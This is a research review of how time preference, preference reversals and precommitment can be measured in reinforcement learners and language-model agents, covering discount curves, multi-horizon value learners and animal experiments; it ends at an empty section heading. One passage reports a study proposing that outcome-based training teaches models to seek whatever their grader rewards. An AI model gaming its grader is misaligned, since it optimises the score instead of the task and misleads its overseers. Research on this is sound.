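# Measuring time preference and commitment-seeking in reinforcement learners and language-model agents

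## What is measured: discounting, preference reversal and precommitment

Time preference is how strongly an agent favours sooner rewards over later ones. Economists and psychologists have long measured it in people and animals by offering a choice between a smaller, sooner reward (SS) and a larger, later one (LL), and researchers can offer artificial agents the same choice. Two further behaviours depend on how this preference changes over time. An agent shows a preference reversal if it prefers LL while both rewards are far off but takes SS once SS is near. It precommits if it removes or penalises one of its own future options before the choice arrives. Some researchers who study how training shapes the goals of AI systems regard precommitment as a sign that an agent has several conflicting learned drives. Whether they are right depends on what an agent with a single consistent goal would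 do in the same position.

### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012), a review of models of precommitment, uses the word for both living organisms and simulations. The agent moves through a series of situations, called states, and some of its actions bring a reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to make some behaviour more likely. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less.

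Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to estimate these values. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm adds α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] to its estimate V(s). The term in brackets is the prediction error, α is a learning rate, and the discount factor γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies the value of later rewards by the same γ, so a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t.

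A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when a program gives it a description of a situation, carries out the action named in its output, such as running a command or sending a message, and returns the result as more text. Developers train these models in stages. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists pre-training on text, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning against results that a program can verify. Only the reinforcement-learning stages involve a reward, usually a score from a grader. So when a researcher asks a language model whether it would take $30 today or $100 in a year, the dollars are not the reward it was trained on, and its developers never set a discount factor for them. Researchers have to infer the model's discount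 rate, if it has a stable one, from its behaviour.

### Discount functions and a reversal in numbers

A discount function d(t) gives the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes after a delay t, with d(0) = 1. Most of the literature uses one of these:

- Exponential: d(t) = γ^t.
- Hyperbolic: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience.
- Quasi-hyperbolic, or β-δ: d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βδ^t for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with β between 0 and 1.

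The exponential rule reduces a reward's value by the same percentage at every step of delay, while the hyperbolic rule reduces it by a large percentage at first and a small one later. In the quasi-hyperbolic rule, δ works as γ does, and β is a single extra discount on every reward that is not immediate. Kurth-Nelson and Redish report that the curves measured in people and animals are steeper than an exponential at short delays and shallower at long ones. They add that it hardly matters for precommitment whether the curve is exactly a hyperbola. One explanation of the shape is based on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a delayed reward disappears before it arrives.

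Suppose SS is 40 units of reward on day 10, LL is 100 units on day 13, and the agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. On day 0, SS is worth 40/11, or about 3.6, and LL is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so the agent prefers LL. On day 10, SS is worth 40 and LL is worth 100/4 = 25, so the agent prefers SS, even though the rewards and their dates have not changed. The preference switches on day 9, when both are worth 20.

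An exponential discounter never reverses its preference in this way. An agent prefers LL when the fraction of value LL keeps after discounting, divided by the fraction SS keeps, exceeds 40/100. Under the exponential rule that ratio is γ^(x+3)/γ^x = γ^3, whatever the number of days x until SS arrives. The agent therefore prefers LL on every day if γ is above about 0.737, and SS on every day if γ is below that. Under the hyperbolic rule the ratio is (1 + x)/(4 + x), which falls from 0.79 ten days ahead to 0.25 on the day itself, so the agent switches from LL to SS when the ratio drops below 0.4. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 also reverses, because its ratio is 0.73 while SS is at least a day away and 0.36 when SS is immediate.

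Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will go on confirming it only if the relative weight of any two dates stays fixed as the present moves forward. This requires d(x + 1)/d(x) to be the same number, γ, for every x, so with d(0) = 1 the discount function is γ^t. Strotz called this the harmony case. Every other discount function produces a reversal for some pair of reward sequences, but not for every pair, so a test with badly chosen amounts can miss a hyperbolic discounter.

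### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Knowing that an agent's discount function produces preference reversals is not enough to predict what the agent will do, because it may or may not take those reversals into account. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) formally defines three policies. They differ in the example once we add an earlier decision of the kind Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe. On day 0 the agent is at a point P. It can go to C, where it will choose between SS and LL on day 10, or it can precommit by going to N, where it can only get LL.

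A naive agent works out the best plan from its current state, takes the first step, and replans at the next state. At P it plans to take LL. Because it expects to follow that plan at C, it values C and N equally and won't give up anything to get N. But when it replans on day 10, it takes SS.

A sophisticated agent chooses the best action given what it will actually do later. At P, it foresees that C leads to SS, worth 3.6 when valued from P, and that N leads to LL, worth 7.1. It therefore goes to N. The measure of its commitment-seeking is the most reward it would give up on day 0 to do so, which here is 3.5 units.

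A resolute agent sticks to the ranking it had at the start. On day 0 it is indifferent between C and N, and on day 10 it takes LL even though SS now has the higher discounted value. It has no reason to give up reward for C either.

Only the sophisticated agent will give up reward to commit itself, so an agent's unwillingness to do so is no evidence that it discounts exponentially. The amount the sophisticated agent will give up depends on when the commitment is offered. One day before C, the amount is zero because the agent is then indifferent between SS and LL. It is about 4.5 units four days before C, but under 0.6 a hundred days before, when both rewards are so distant that the difference between them matters little to the agent.

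An agent can also show sophistication without making any payment. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent with k = 1 can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (30). At either decision it can go home instead, for a reward of 0. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The naive agent buys the membership and goes home, while the resolute agent buys it and exercises. The sophisticated agent has no way to bind itself to exercising, so it never buys the membership. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. An observer who saw only the refusal could easily mistake it for plain impatience or a dislike of exercise.

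Skalse and Abate prove that, for an exponential discounter, naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are all the same as optimal policies.

### What a consistent agent pays to lose an option

Let A be a set of options and u(x) the worth of option x to the agent now. If the agent will later pick whatever is best by its present ranking, the set is worth as much as its best member, so U(A) = max u(x) over the x in A. If removing some options leaves a smaller set B, the best member of B cannot be better than the best member of A. Therefore U(B) ≤ U(A), and the most utility the agent would give up for the removal, U(B) − U(A), is never above zero. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models the standard decision-maker this way, and defines a preference for commitment as strictly preferring some subset of a set to the whole set.

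An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 will take LL on day 10. At P it values C and N equally, at 25.4, so it pays nothing to enter N. With γ = 0.7 it will take SS, and at P it already values SS (1.13) above LL (0.97), so it would enter N only if paid to.

The sophisticated hyperbolic agent departs from the benchmark because it will not pick by its present ranking. For that agent the value of a set is the present worth of whatever it will pick later, and removing SS changes the pick. But a positive price points to a reversal only if several other things hold:

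- The agent's preferences are stable apart from discounting. A taste that will change by day 10 for some other reason can also make it worth closing off an option.
- The agent makes no errors. If the γ = 0.9 agent takes SS by mistake one time in twenty, N is worth about 0.57 units more to it than C, with no reversal anywhere.
- No other player sees the restriction and reacts to it.
- Facing an option costs nothing in time, effort or temptation.

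If one of these fails, the payment has another possible explanation. Uncertainty about the future gives an agent a reason not to pay for commitment, because an option that might turn out to be the best is worth keeping. Strotz thought this was why people do not precommit more often. Even a sophisticated agent whose preferences reverse may therefore decline to pay.

### Willpower and commitment toward others

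Precommitment is easily confused with willpower, which means not taking a tempting option that is still available. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) complained that economists had discussed inconsistency and precommitment without directly addressing self-control. Gul and Pesendorfer later included both precommitment and self-control in one formula. In their model, u ranks options when the agent can commit to them in advance, and v ranks options by how tempting they are. The value of a set of options is max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with both maxima taken over the set.

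Their example is a choice of lunch, and the numbers here are invented. Let a vegetarian dish have u = 10 and v = 0, and a hamburger u = 4 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. With both on the menu, the agent still picks the vegetarian dish, because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 7, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. The agent has the willpower to resist the hamburger and would still give up as much as 3 units of utility to have it removed. If the hamburger's v is 8 instead, the agent gives in, the menu is worth 4, and the agent would give up as much as 6 to have the hamburger removed. An agent can therefore have willpower and still seek commitment, so measuring one does not measure the other. The model also shows that an agent can seek commitment without any preference reversal. Its preferences stay the same from morning to lunchtime, but it will still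 restrict its menu because resisting temptation lowers its utility.

Strategic commitment, which aims to influence others, is a separate case. A general who burns the bridge behind the army gives up retreat to change what the enemy does. Even a perfectly consistent agent with one goal can gain from this, because the benefit comes from the other side's response. A test of precommitment should therefore have no opponent, and no observer whose later behaviour depends on the restriction. This is harder to arrange for a language model, which always has a user or a grader.

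### Why the question arises for trained agents

The standard training rule discounts exponentially, and a learner that had absorbed that rule would have no use for precommitment. Shard theory is a research programme based on the idea that trained agents absorb something else. The forum entry *Shard Theory* defines shards, here called drives, as computations in a neural network that particular contexts activate and that steer behaviour. Reward strengthens the circuits behind a drive, making similar situations more likely to activate it again. Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* applies the theory to both artificial learners and humans. Proponents use the example of a shopper who stays out of the sweets aisle. Someone who weighed sweets, health and leisure on one consistent scale would decide whether to buy sweets and have no reason to avoid the aisle. If the sight of sweets activates a separate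 drive, the drives active beforehand can prevent this by steering the shopper away from the aisle. The proponents admit that they do not yet have a good account of why immediate and delayed rewards should activate different drives, which the argument needs to explain preference reversals over time.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence that a network can have more than one goal. It studied a network trained to reach cheese that always lay near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. Straight-line distance to the cheese improved the predictions even after the researchers controlled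 for the number of steps. Discounting alone does not easily explain this, because the delay depends on the number of steps. The study does not test precommitment, since the network had no way to close off a route.

Several goals can also influence an agent without conflicting. Brown and Young trained 108 small maze agents on one goal object or on two in sequence, then offered them pairs of objects. For agents trained on two, the first goal still affected their choices after the second stage. Yet in about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had a roughly consistent ranking of the objects, and an agent like that may never give anything up to restrict its later choices. Because the agents chose between objects and not between dates, the result doesn't show whether their preferences would hold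 steady over time.

Other researchers expect training to push toward a single goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proposes that reinforcement learning on outcomes teaches models to seek whatever the grader rewards, because tracking the grader raises reward under almost any reward function. Earlier work had found that OpenAI's o3 model reasoned more about its grader as one such training run went on. The researchers tested the hypothesis on four checkpoints from that run, which included no safety training. If it is right, a model's beliefs about its grader should affect the later checkpoints more than the earlier ones. In a forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant agrees that shard theory describes current language models fairly well but expects more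 intelligent and reflective systems to maximise some goal. Another suspects that a drive capable of planning would eventually take control of the rest. If they are right, an agent might give up reward to restrict itself while one drive is still gaining control, and stop doing so once that drive controls the others.

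## Building a reinforcement learner with a known discount curve

A researcher can test a method for measuring time preference on agents whose discounting they have set before using it on an unfamiliar agent. A sound method should return k = 0.05 for a learner built with k = 0.05, and should find no preference reversals in a learner with a constant γ. Nobody knows the right answer for a language model, so a measurement error could easily go unnoticed.

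Even a simple choice can mislead about how patient a learner is. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. With exponential discounting, the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is above 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. A learner with γ = 0.1 goes left because the 50 comes too late to matter much. A learner with γ = 0.9 also goes left, because the loss matters almost as much as the gain before it. Interpreting the left choice as impatience would be wrong for the second learner, and testing both learners would reveal the mistake.

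In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) estimated discount factors from the activity of single neurons in mice. They made a similar check by running their fitting procedure on simulated data, and found that its estimates were robust and that the number of trials was the main limit on accuracy.

An exponential learner is easy to build because the builder only has to choose γ. A hyperbolic learner is harder to build because temporal-difference learning relies on the Bellman equation, under which the value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Suppose that k = 1 and the next state has a hyperbolic value of 10. That value could come from a reward of 10 available there or from a reward of 100 nine steps later. From one step earlier, the first reward is worth 10/2 = 5 and the second is worth 100/11, or about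 9.1. The two cases require different multipliers, so the learner can't calculate the earlier value from the next state's value alone.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) presents a way around this that keeps temporal-difference learning. The method is based on an argument about risk that the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou published in 1998.

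### Discounting as the risk of losing a reward

An animal that stores food may lose it to a raider before eating it. Let s(t) be the probability that a reward is still available after a delay t. An agent that maximizes expected reward values a reward r at s(t)·r, so s(t) acts as its discount function. The hazard rate is h(t) = −(d/dt) ln s(t).

If the agent knows that the hazard rate is a constant λ, then s(t) = e^(−λt). This is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). A γ of 0.95 corresponds to a 5% chance of loss at each step.

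Now suppose that the hazard rate is constant but the agent does not know its value. The agent has a prior p(λ), a probability distribution over the values it might have, and must average the survival probability over them:

s(t) = ∫ p(λ) e^(−λt) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity.

Sozou took an exponential prior with mean k, p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Putting this in gives

s(t) = (1/k) ∫ e^(−(1/k + t)λ) dλ = (1/k) · 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

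which is the hyperbola. The curve flattens because a reward that survives a long delay probably faces a low hazard, so the low values of λ dominate the average at long delays. Other priors give other curves. A uniform prior between 0 and k, for instance, gives (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

In this account, k measures how much risk the agent expects. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's assumptions exclude a plain dislike of waiting. An agent that has one goal and is uncertain about the world could therefore have a hyperbolic discount curve.

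However, such an agent need not reverse its preferences. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the rule for updating the prior as time passes without a loss. For Sozou's prior, the expected hazard falls from k at the start to k/(1 + kt) at time t. In the earlier example, SS is worth 40 on day 10, LL is worth 100 on day 13 and k = 1 per day. If one unknown hazard threatens both rewards and neither has disappeared by day 10, the updated chance that LL will last three more days is 11/14, or 0.79. LL is then worth 79 against 40 for SS, so the agent still waits. It takes SS only if it goes back to its original prior on day 10.

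### The hyperbola as a mixture of exponentials

Substituting γ = e^(−λ) turns Sozou's average over hazard rates into an average over discount factors. The term e^(−λt) becomes γ^t, e^(−λ/k) becomes γ^(1/k), and dλ becomes −dγ/γ, which gives

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1) and γ running from 0 to 1.

A further change of variable gives a second version, 1/(1 + kt) = ∫ γ^(kt) dγ, which is identical to the first when k = 1.

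Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following some policy. This value is a sum of future rewards, each multiplied by its discount, so the weights that combine exponential discount curves into a hyperbolic one also combine exponential values into a hyperbolic value. Fedus and colleagues show that the hyperbolic value is the integral of w(γ)Q^γ(s, a) over γ, where Q^γ is the ordinary exponential value, provided that these sums are finite. Each Q^γ satisfies its own Bellman equation, so standard methods can learn it. Together, the Q^γ can also distinguish rewards that have the same hyperbolic value. When k = 1, a reward of 10 now and a reward of 100 nine steps later both have a hyperbolic value of 10, but a learner with γ = 0.5 values them at 10 and about 0.2.

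Every Q^γ in the integral must refer to the same policy. Standard Q-learning does not ensure this, because it estimates the value of whatever policy is best for each γ. In the example with SS and LL, an estimate with γ above 0.737 would be computed as if the agent later takes LL, and one with γ below 0.737 as if it takes SS. A weighted average of the two would not be the value of any policy the agent could follow. Samiei and colleagues avoid this problem by updating every estimate with the action probabilities of the policy their learner follows.

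### One network with many value heads

The practical version replaces the integral with a Riemann sum, which adds up the areas of a finite number of rectangles. The learner is a single neural network that turns the current state into a list of features. From these features, several small output layers, called heads, each estimate action values for a different discount factor γᵢ. Training proceeds as follows:

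1. The agent acts and records the state, action, reward and next state.
2. Each head computes its own prediction error using γᵢ, and the errors train both the heads and the shared part of the network.
3. To choose an action, the agent computes Σ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) w(γᵢ) Qᵢ(s, a) for each action and picks the largest.

All the heads learn from the same reward, so a conflict between nearer and more distant rewards can arise in a learner with only one reward function.

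The number and position of the heads determine how close the sum comes to the hyperbola. For k = 1, every weight w(γ) is 1. With four heads at γ = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, each standing for an interval of width 0.25, the sum discounts a reward three steps away to 0.25 × (0 + 0.016 + 0.125 + 0.422) = 0.141 of its value, when the correct fraction is 0.25. The table compares this with four heads at the midpoints of the same intervals (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) and ten heads at 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9.

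| Delay | 1/(1 + t) | Four heads, lower edges | Four heads, midpoints | Ten heads, lower edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.141 | 0.242 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

These errors also change when the preference reverses. The exact hyperbolic agent in the example switches on day 9, but the learner with four heads at the lower edges already prefers SS on day 4. The other two approximations switch between days 8 and 9, even though they undervalue distant rewards by a large factor. Researchers who calibrate a test on one of these learners should compare its results with the curve the heads produce, which may differ from the intended one.

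The largest γ matters most at long delays, because the other terms decay faster. Fedus and colleagues therefore spaced their discount factors more closely near 1, but kept them below 1 because learning can become unstable there. Any such cap eventually makes the curve exponential, with the largest γ as its discount factor. A true hyperbola can also give an infinite total if the task never ends. With k = 1, for example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Fedus and colleagues considered only tasks that end.

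### Pathworld

The first test was Pathworld, an environment where the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and pays a reward of i. In each test episode, the environment drew a hidden hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent could die at any step before reaching the reward. The true expected reward of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). The learner trained without any hazard but with hyperbolic discounting, which should give the same values if Sozou's argument holds.

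Fedus and colleagues compared the learner's estimates with the true values and averaged the squared errors over the paths. They repeated the comparison with the wrong k and with hazards drawn from a uniform distribution with the same mean.

| Discounting | Error, exponential hazards | Error, uniform hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.235 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 | |
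| Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 | |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 | |
| Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.566 | 0.266 |

With the right k and a largest γ of 0.999, the many-headed learner reproduced the hyperbola almost exactly, with an error of 0.002. The error rose to 0.233 when the largest γ was 0.99 and to 1.638 when it was 0.95.

The evidence that hyperbolic discounting is robust to a mistaken prior is weaker. Fedus and colleagues write that a hyperbolic learner with the wrong k still does better than an exponential one. This was true for k = 0.1, but k = 0.025 and k = 0.2 both gave larger errors than the best single γ, 0.975. Under uniform hazards, the hyperbolic learner had only a small advantage over γ = 0.975.

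A test based on choices could miss these errors in the learner's value estimates. When offered all the paths, the learner with γ = 0.975 picks path 4, which ties with path 5 as the best choice under the true values. A choice between path 1 and path 12 distinguishes the two kinds of discounting. The hyperbolic values are 0.95 and 1.46, so a hyperbolic learner takes path 12, the longer path. The exponential values are 0.98 and 0.31, so an exponential learner takes path 1.

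The Pathworld experiment shows that the network can learn values under a discount curve that its builder chose. It cannot show a preference reversal or precommitment, because the agent makes only one decision, at the start, and cannot reconsider it or restrict a later one.

### Atari and the source of the gains

Fedus and colleagues then added the heads to Rainbow, a strong agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning, and trained it on Atari 2600 games. Their version, Hyper-Rainbow, chose actions based on their hyperbolically discounted values. It beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

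Hyper-Rainbow differed from Rainbow by learning values for many discount factors and acting on a hyperbolic combination of them. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers built Multi-Rainbow, which learned the same set of values but acted on only one, with a fixed γ. It did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, with no significant difference between the two. The gain thus came from learning over many horizons as an auxiliary task (an extra prediction problem that improves the features a network learns), and acting hyperbolically contributed little or nothing.

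One reason may be that Atari games contain little of the uncertain hazard that would reward hyperbolic discounting. The main source of risk was that the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action. Another reason may be the cap on γ. For Atari, Fedus and colleagues list a largest γ of 0.99 and a hyperbolic exponent of 0.01, which corresponds to k. If Hyper-Rainbow used the same settings, it could not have followed the hyperbola very far. A reward 100 steps away should keep half its value, but an average of discount factors up to 0.99 can give it at most 0.99^100, or 0.37. At 500 steps, the hyperbola gives 0.17 and the average can give at most 0.007.

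Across all 60 games, Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow on 39 and lower on 18. Some differences were large. On Seaquest the score rose from about 11,800 with Rainbow to 65,000 with Multi-Rainbow, while on Private Eye it fell from about 21,600 to 900. The extra heads also interfered with Rainbow's prioritised replay, which trains more often on experiences with large prediction errors. Averaging the errors of all the heads seems to have set the priorities poorly, and using only the error of the head with the largest γ gave better preliminary results.

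An agent's game score doesn't show how it discounts, because two agents with different discount curves can get nearly equal scores. A calibration has to use choices on which the two agents would differ.

### From when does the delay count?

A builder who has chosen a discount curve must also decide whether the agent measures delays from the present step or from the beginning of the episode. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) describes the difference using two properties. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent gives at time s to a reward at time t. Discounting is multiplicative if D(s, t) = D(s, u)·D(u, t) for any time u in between, and time-homogeneous if D(s, t) depends only on the delay t − s. Under mild conditions, exponential discounting is the only kind with both properties.

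An agent that measures delays from the present uses 1/(1 + k(t − s)), which is time-homogeneous but not multiplicative, and its plans can change as it moves forward. An agent that measures delays from the start uses (1 + ks)/(1 + kt), which is multiplicative but not time-homogeneous. This second agent keeps to its first plan, which makes it resolute in the terms used earlier, but its policy must depend on the elapsed time. The hazard-based agent that updates its prior uses these same weights.

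The learner of Fedus and colleagues discounts each reward by its delay from the current step. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, object that this resets the objective at every step, so the learner's policy may not be optimal for any fixed objective. They keep the heads but make the weight of head i at step t proportional to wᵢγᵢ^t, which shifts weight toward the more patient heads as the episode goes on.

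On day 10 of the example, fixed weights of 0.25 on each of the table's four midpoint heads give LL a discount factor of 0.24. LL is then worth 24 against 40 for SS, so the agent takes SS. For the same heads, the time-dependent weights put 97% on the one with γ = 0.875. This raises LL's discount factor to 0.66 and its value to 66, so the agent waits.

Moghimi and colleagues tested the change on 50 Atari games, using hyperbolic discounting in both versions. The time-consistent agent did better on 39 of them, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. It also did considerably better than an agent that also observed the time but used the inconsistent objective. Consistency appears to help an agent earn reward, but a researcher studying preference reversals will want the inconsistent version.

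Schultheis and colleagues and Moghimi and colleagues both write that the fixed policy of the 2019 learner cannot capture preference reversals. They mean reversals in which an agent faces the same two delays early and late in an episode and chooses differently because its expected hazard has fallen. In the reversal defined earlier, the dates of the two rewards stay fixed while the agent approaches them. The 2019 learner can show this kind of reversal but the time-consistent learners cannot, so a researcher could use the 2019 learner as a positive case and a time-consistent learner as a control. A sound test of reversal should distinguish the two.

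An agent that measures delays from the present can be naive or sophisticated, and the sophisticated kind is harder to specify. Skalse and Abate prove that in any task that ends, naive and resolute policies each correspond to a unique set of action values, but two sophisticated policies can give different values in the same task. They single out one sophisticated policy by requiring that it ignore elapsed time and choose with equal probability among actions of equal value. A sophisticated test agent needs a rule of this sort, or two copies with the same discount curve may behave differently.

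An agent's choices also depend on its attitude to risk, so calibration is simplest with rewards that are certain. Moghimi and colleagues give an example with six targets at different distances, most of which pay one of two amounts with equal probability. Switching from γ = 0.8 to hyperbolic discounting at k = 1 moves an agent that cares only about expected reward from the second-nearest target to the nearest, so it looks less patient. The same switch moves a moderately risk-averse agent from the third-nearest target to the fifth, so it looks more patient.

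### Other curves and learned weights

Two heads are enough to reproduce quasi-hyperbolic discounting exactly. The curve equals (1 − β) times an exponential with γ = 0, which counts only the immediate reward, plus β times an exponential with γ = δ. An agent that gives equal weight to heads with γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 therefore matches the earlier example, where β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Because the match is exact, this agent is perhaps the cleanest first test for a method meant to detect reversals.

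Other methods work with more general curves. For tasks with a known end, Moghimi and colleagues compute values backward from the last step, using d(t + 1)/d(t) as the discount factor at step t. Schultheis and colleagues do something similar in continuous time with a neural network that takes state and time as inputs. They also estimated the parameters of a discount function from decisions in two simulated problems.

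Ko and Huh's method chooses actions without a learned value function. It simulates many possible futures from the current state and calculates how a small change in that state would alter the total discounted reward. It averages these sensitivities to choose an action, always measuring delay from the moment of decision. Where the agent's plans would otherwise change over time, the method looks for an equilibrium, a policy from which the agent has no reason to deviate at any moment given that it will follow the policy later. An agent following such a policy resembles the sophisticated agent. In Ko and Huh's tests, the method was more accurate and stable than the value-based methods, but it needs a differentiable simulator. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) addresses when such equilibria exist and how to compute them by repeatedly improving a policy.

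In all these methods the builder chooses the discount function. Samiei and colleagues let the learner set the weights itself. Their agent keeps ten tables of action values, with discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and a small network weights the tables according to the current state. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error of the combined value, without discounting that value. The agent faced three grid tasks in turn: collecting scattered rewards, reaching a goal while avoiding lava, and reaching a large reward before it disappeared and then collecting small ones.

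The agent earned between 36 and 40 points per episode, about as much as with the best fixed discount factors. In the first task it put most weight on discount factors that did well on their own, and in the second it usually did so. In the third, four runs settled on good discount factors and five gave more weight to poor ones, but the agent still reached the large reward in every run. The method has so far worked only with tables, in small environments.

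Such an agent would be a harder test for a measurement method because its discounting can vary from one state to another. A researcher can still calculate the discount curve from the weights in each state and compare it with an estimate from behaviour. This comparison should expose the error in a method that assumes one discount rate per agent.

### Many discount factors in the brain

The idea of combining exponential learners came partly from models of animals. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) built an agent from many small units, each with its own γ and value estimates, that together produced hyperbolic discounting. The units' influence on action depends on sampling among them, whereas Fedus and colleagues compute a weighted average.

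Recordings from mice provide some support for the components of this model. Masset and colleagues studied dopamine neurons, whose firing resembles the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. Mice learned that four odours predicted water after delays of 0.6 to 9.375 seconds. Across 50 neurons, exponential curves fitted the responses to the odours better than hyperbolic ones, and the estimated discount factors varied widely, with a mean of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers recorded 43 neurons in both this task and a second one, where the mice moved along a virtual track. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks correlated at 0.45, which suggests that they are partly a property of the individual cell.

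Other recordings suggest a range of time horizons. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats reflect different time horizons in different parts of the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025) describes work by Margarida Sousa and colleagues in which dopamine neurons together encoded a map of the timing and size of possible rewards.

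A mixture of neurons that each discount exponentially could therefore explain why whole animals discount hyperbolically, but the link to behaviour has not yet been shown. Masset and colleagues also estimated discounting from how often the mice licked in anticipation of water, and found no correlation with the neurons' discount factors.

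## Giving reinforcement learners a chance to precommit

In Pathworld, the hyperbolic learner could not guard against a later change of preference. A test of precommitment needs an earlier decision where the agent can remove SS from a later choice. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) built such a task in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* and ran four learners on it. All four discount hyperbolically in simple settings, but only one precommitted. A discount curve that produces reversals is therefore not enough for precommitment, because the way a learner stores and updates its values also matters.

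### The pigeon experiments

The task comes from experiments on pigeons. Rachlin and Green (1972) let the birds choose between a small immediate food reward and a larger delayed one, and added an earlier choice between two options. After a wait of T seconds, one option led to the original choice and the other led only to the large delayed reward. When T was short, the pigeons picked the first option and then took the small reward, but when T was long, they picked the second.

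Ainslie (1974) gave pigeons a single key. Pecking it brought a small reward, and not pecking it brought a larger one later. Most of the pigeons pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking this key kept the small-reward option from appearing. Three of the ten pigeons pecked it consistently. They stopped when it no longer had this effect, so its colour alone does not explain their pecking. The other seven never learned to use it, so an agent may fail to precommit because it has not learned how.

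A commitment can also penalise SS without removing it. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons that had committed could still take the smaller reward but were punished if they did, and they occasionally took it.

In 2010, Kurth-Nelson and Redish knew of no experiment on this form of precommitment in people. *Restricting Temptations* describes a later one, in which men chose between seeing a mildly appealing erotic image at once and a highly rated one after a delay. In one condition, they could remove the immediate option in advance. In another, they could choose to wait but change their minds at any time. All trials lasted equally long, so choosing the immediate image saved no time overall. The non-binding condition works much like Ainslie's ineffective key, since it shows how often people choose to wait when doing so doesn't remove the immediate option.

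### The task worked by hand

In the version for reinforcement learners, the agent starts at P and moves to either C or N, which takes 100 steps either way. At C it chooses between SS, a reward of 10 after 1 step, and LL, a reward of 50 after 50 steps. At N it can only wait for LL. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step.

At C, SS is worth 10/(1 + 1) = 5 and LL is worth 50/(1 + 50) = 0.98. The agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its value, so it should take SS about 5.1 times as often as LL, or 84% of the time. In the simulation the ratio was 5.2 to 1.

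At P, all the delays are 100 steps longer. SS is worth 10/102 = 0.098 and LL is worth 50/151 = 0.331, so the order has reversed. N is worth 0.331 because it always leads to LL. C leads to SS 84% of the time and to LL the other 16%, so it is worth 0.84 × 0.098 + 0.16 × 0.331 = 0.136. The agent should therefore prefer N by 2.4 to 1, and in the simulation it did by 2.3 to 1.

With the other numbers unchanged, the result holds for any SS reward between 1.96 and 33.8. The agent takes SS more often than LL at C if the reward is above 1.96, and at P it prefers N to C as long as the reward is below 33.8.

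### Why three of the four models cannot precommit

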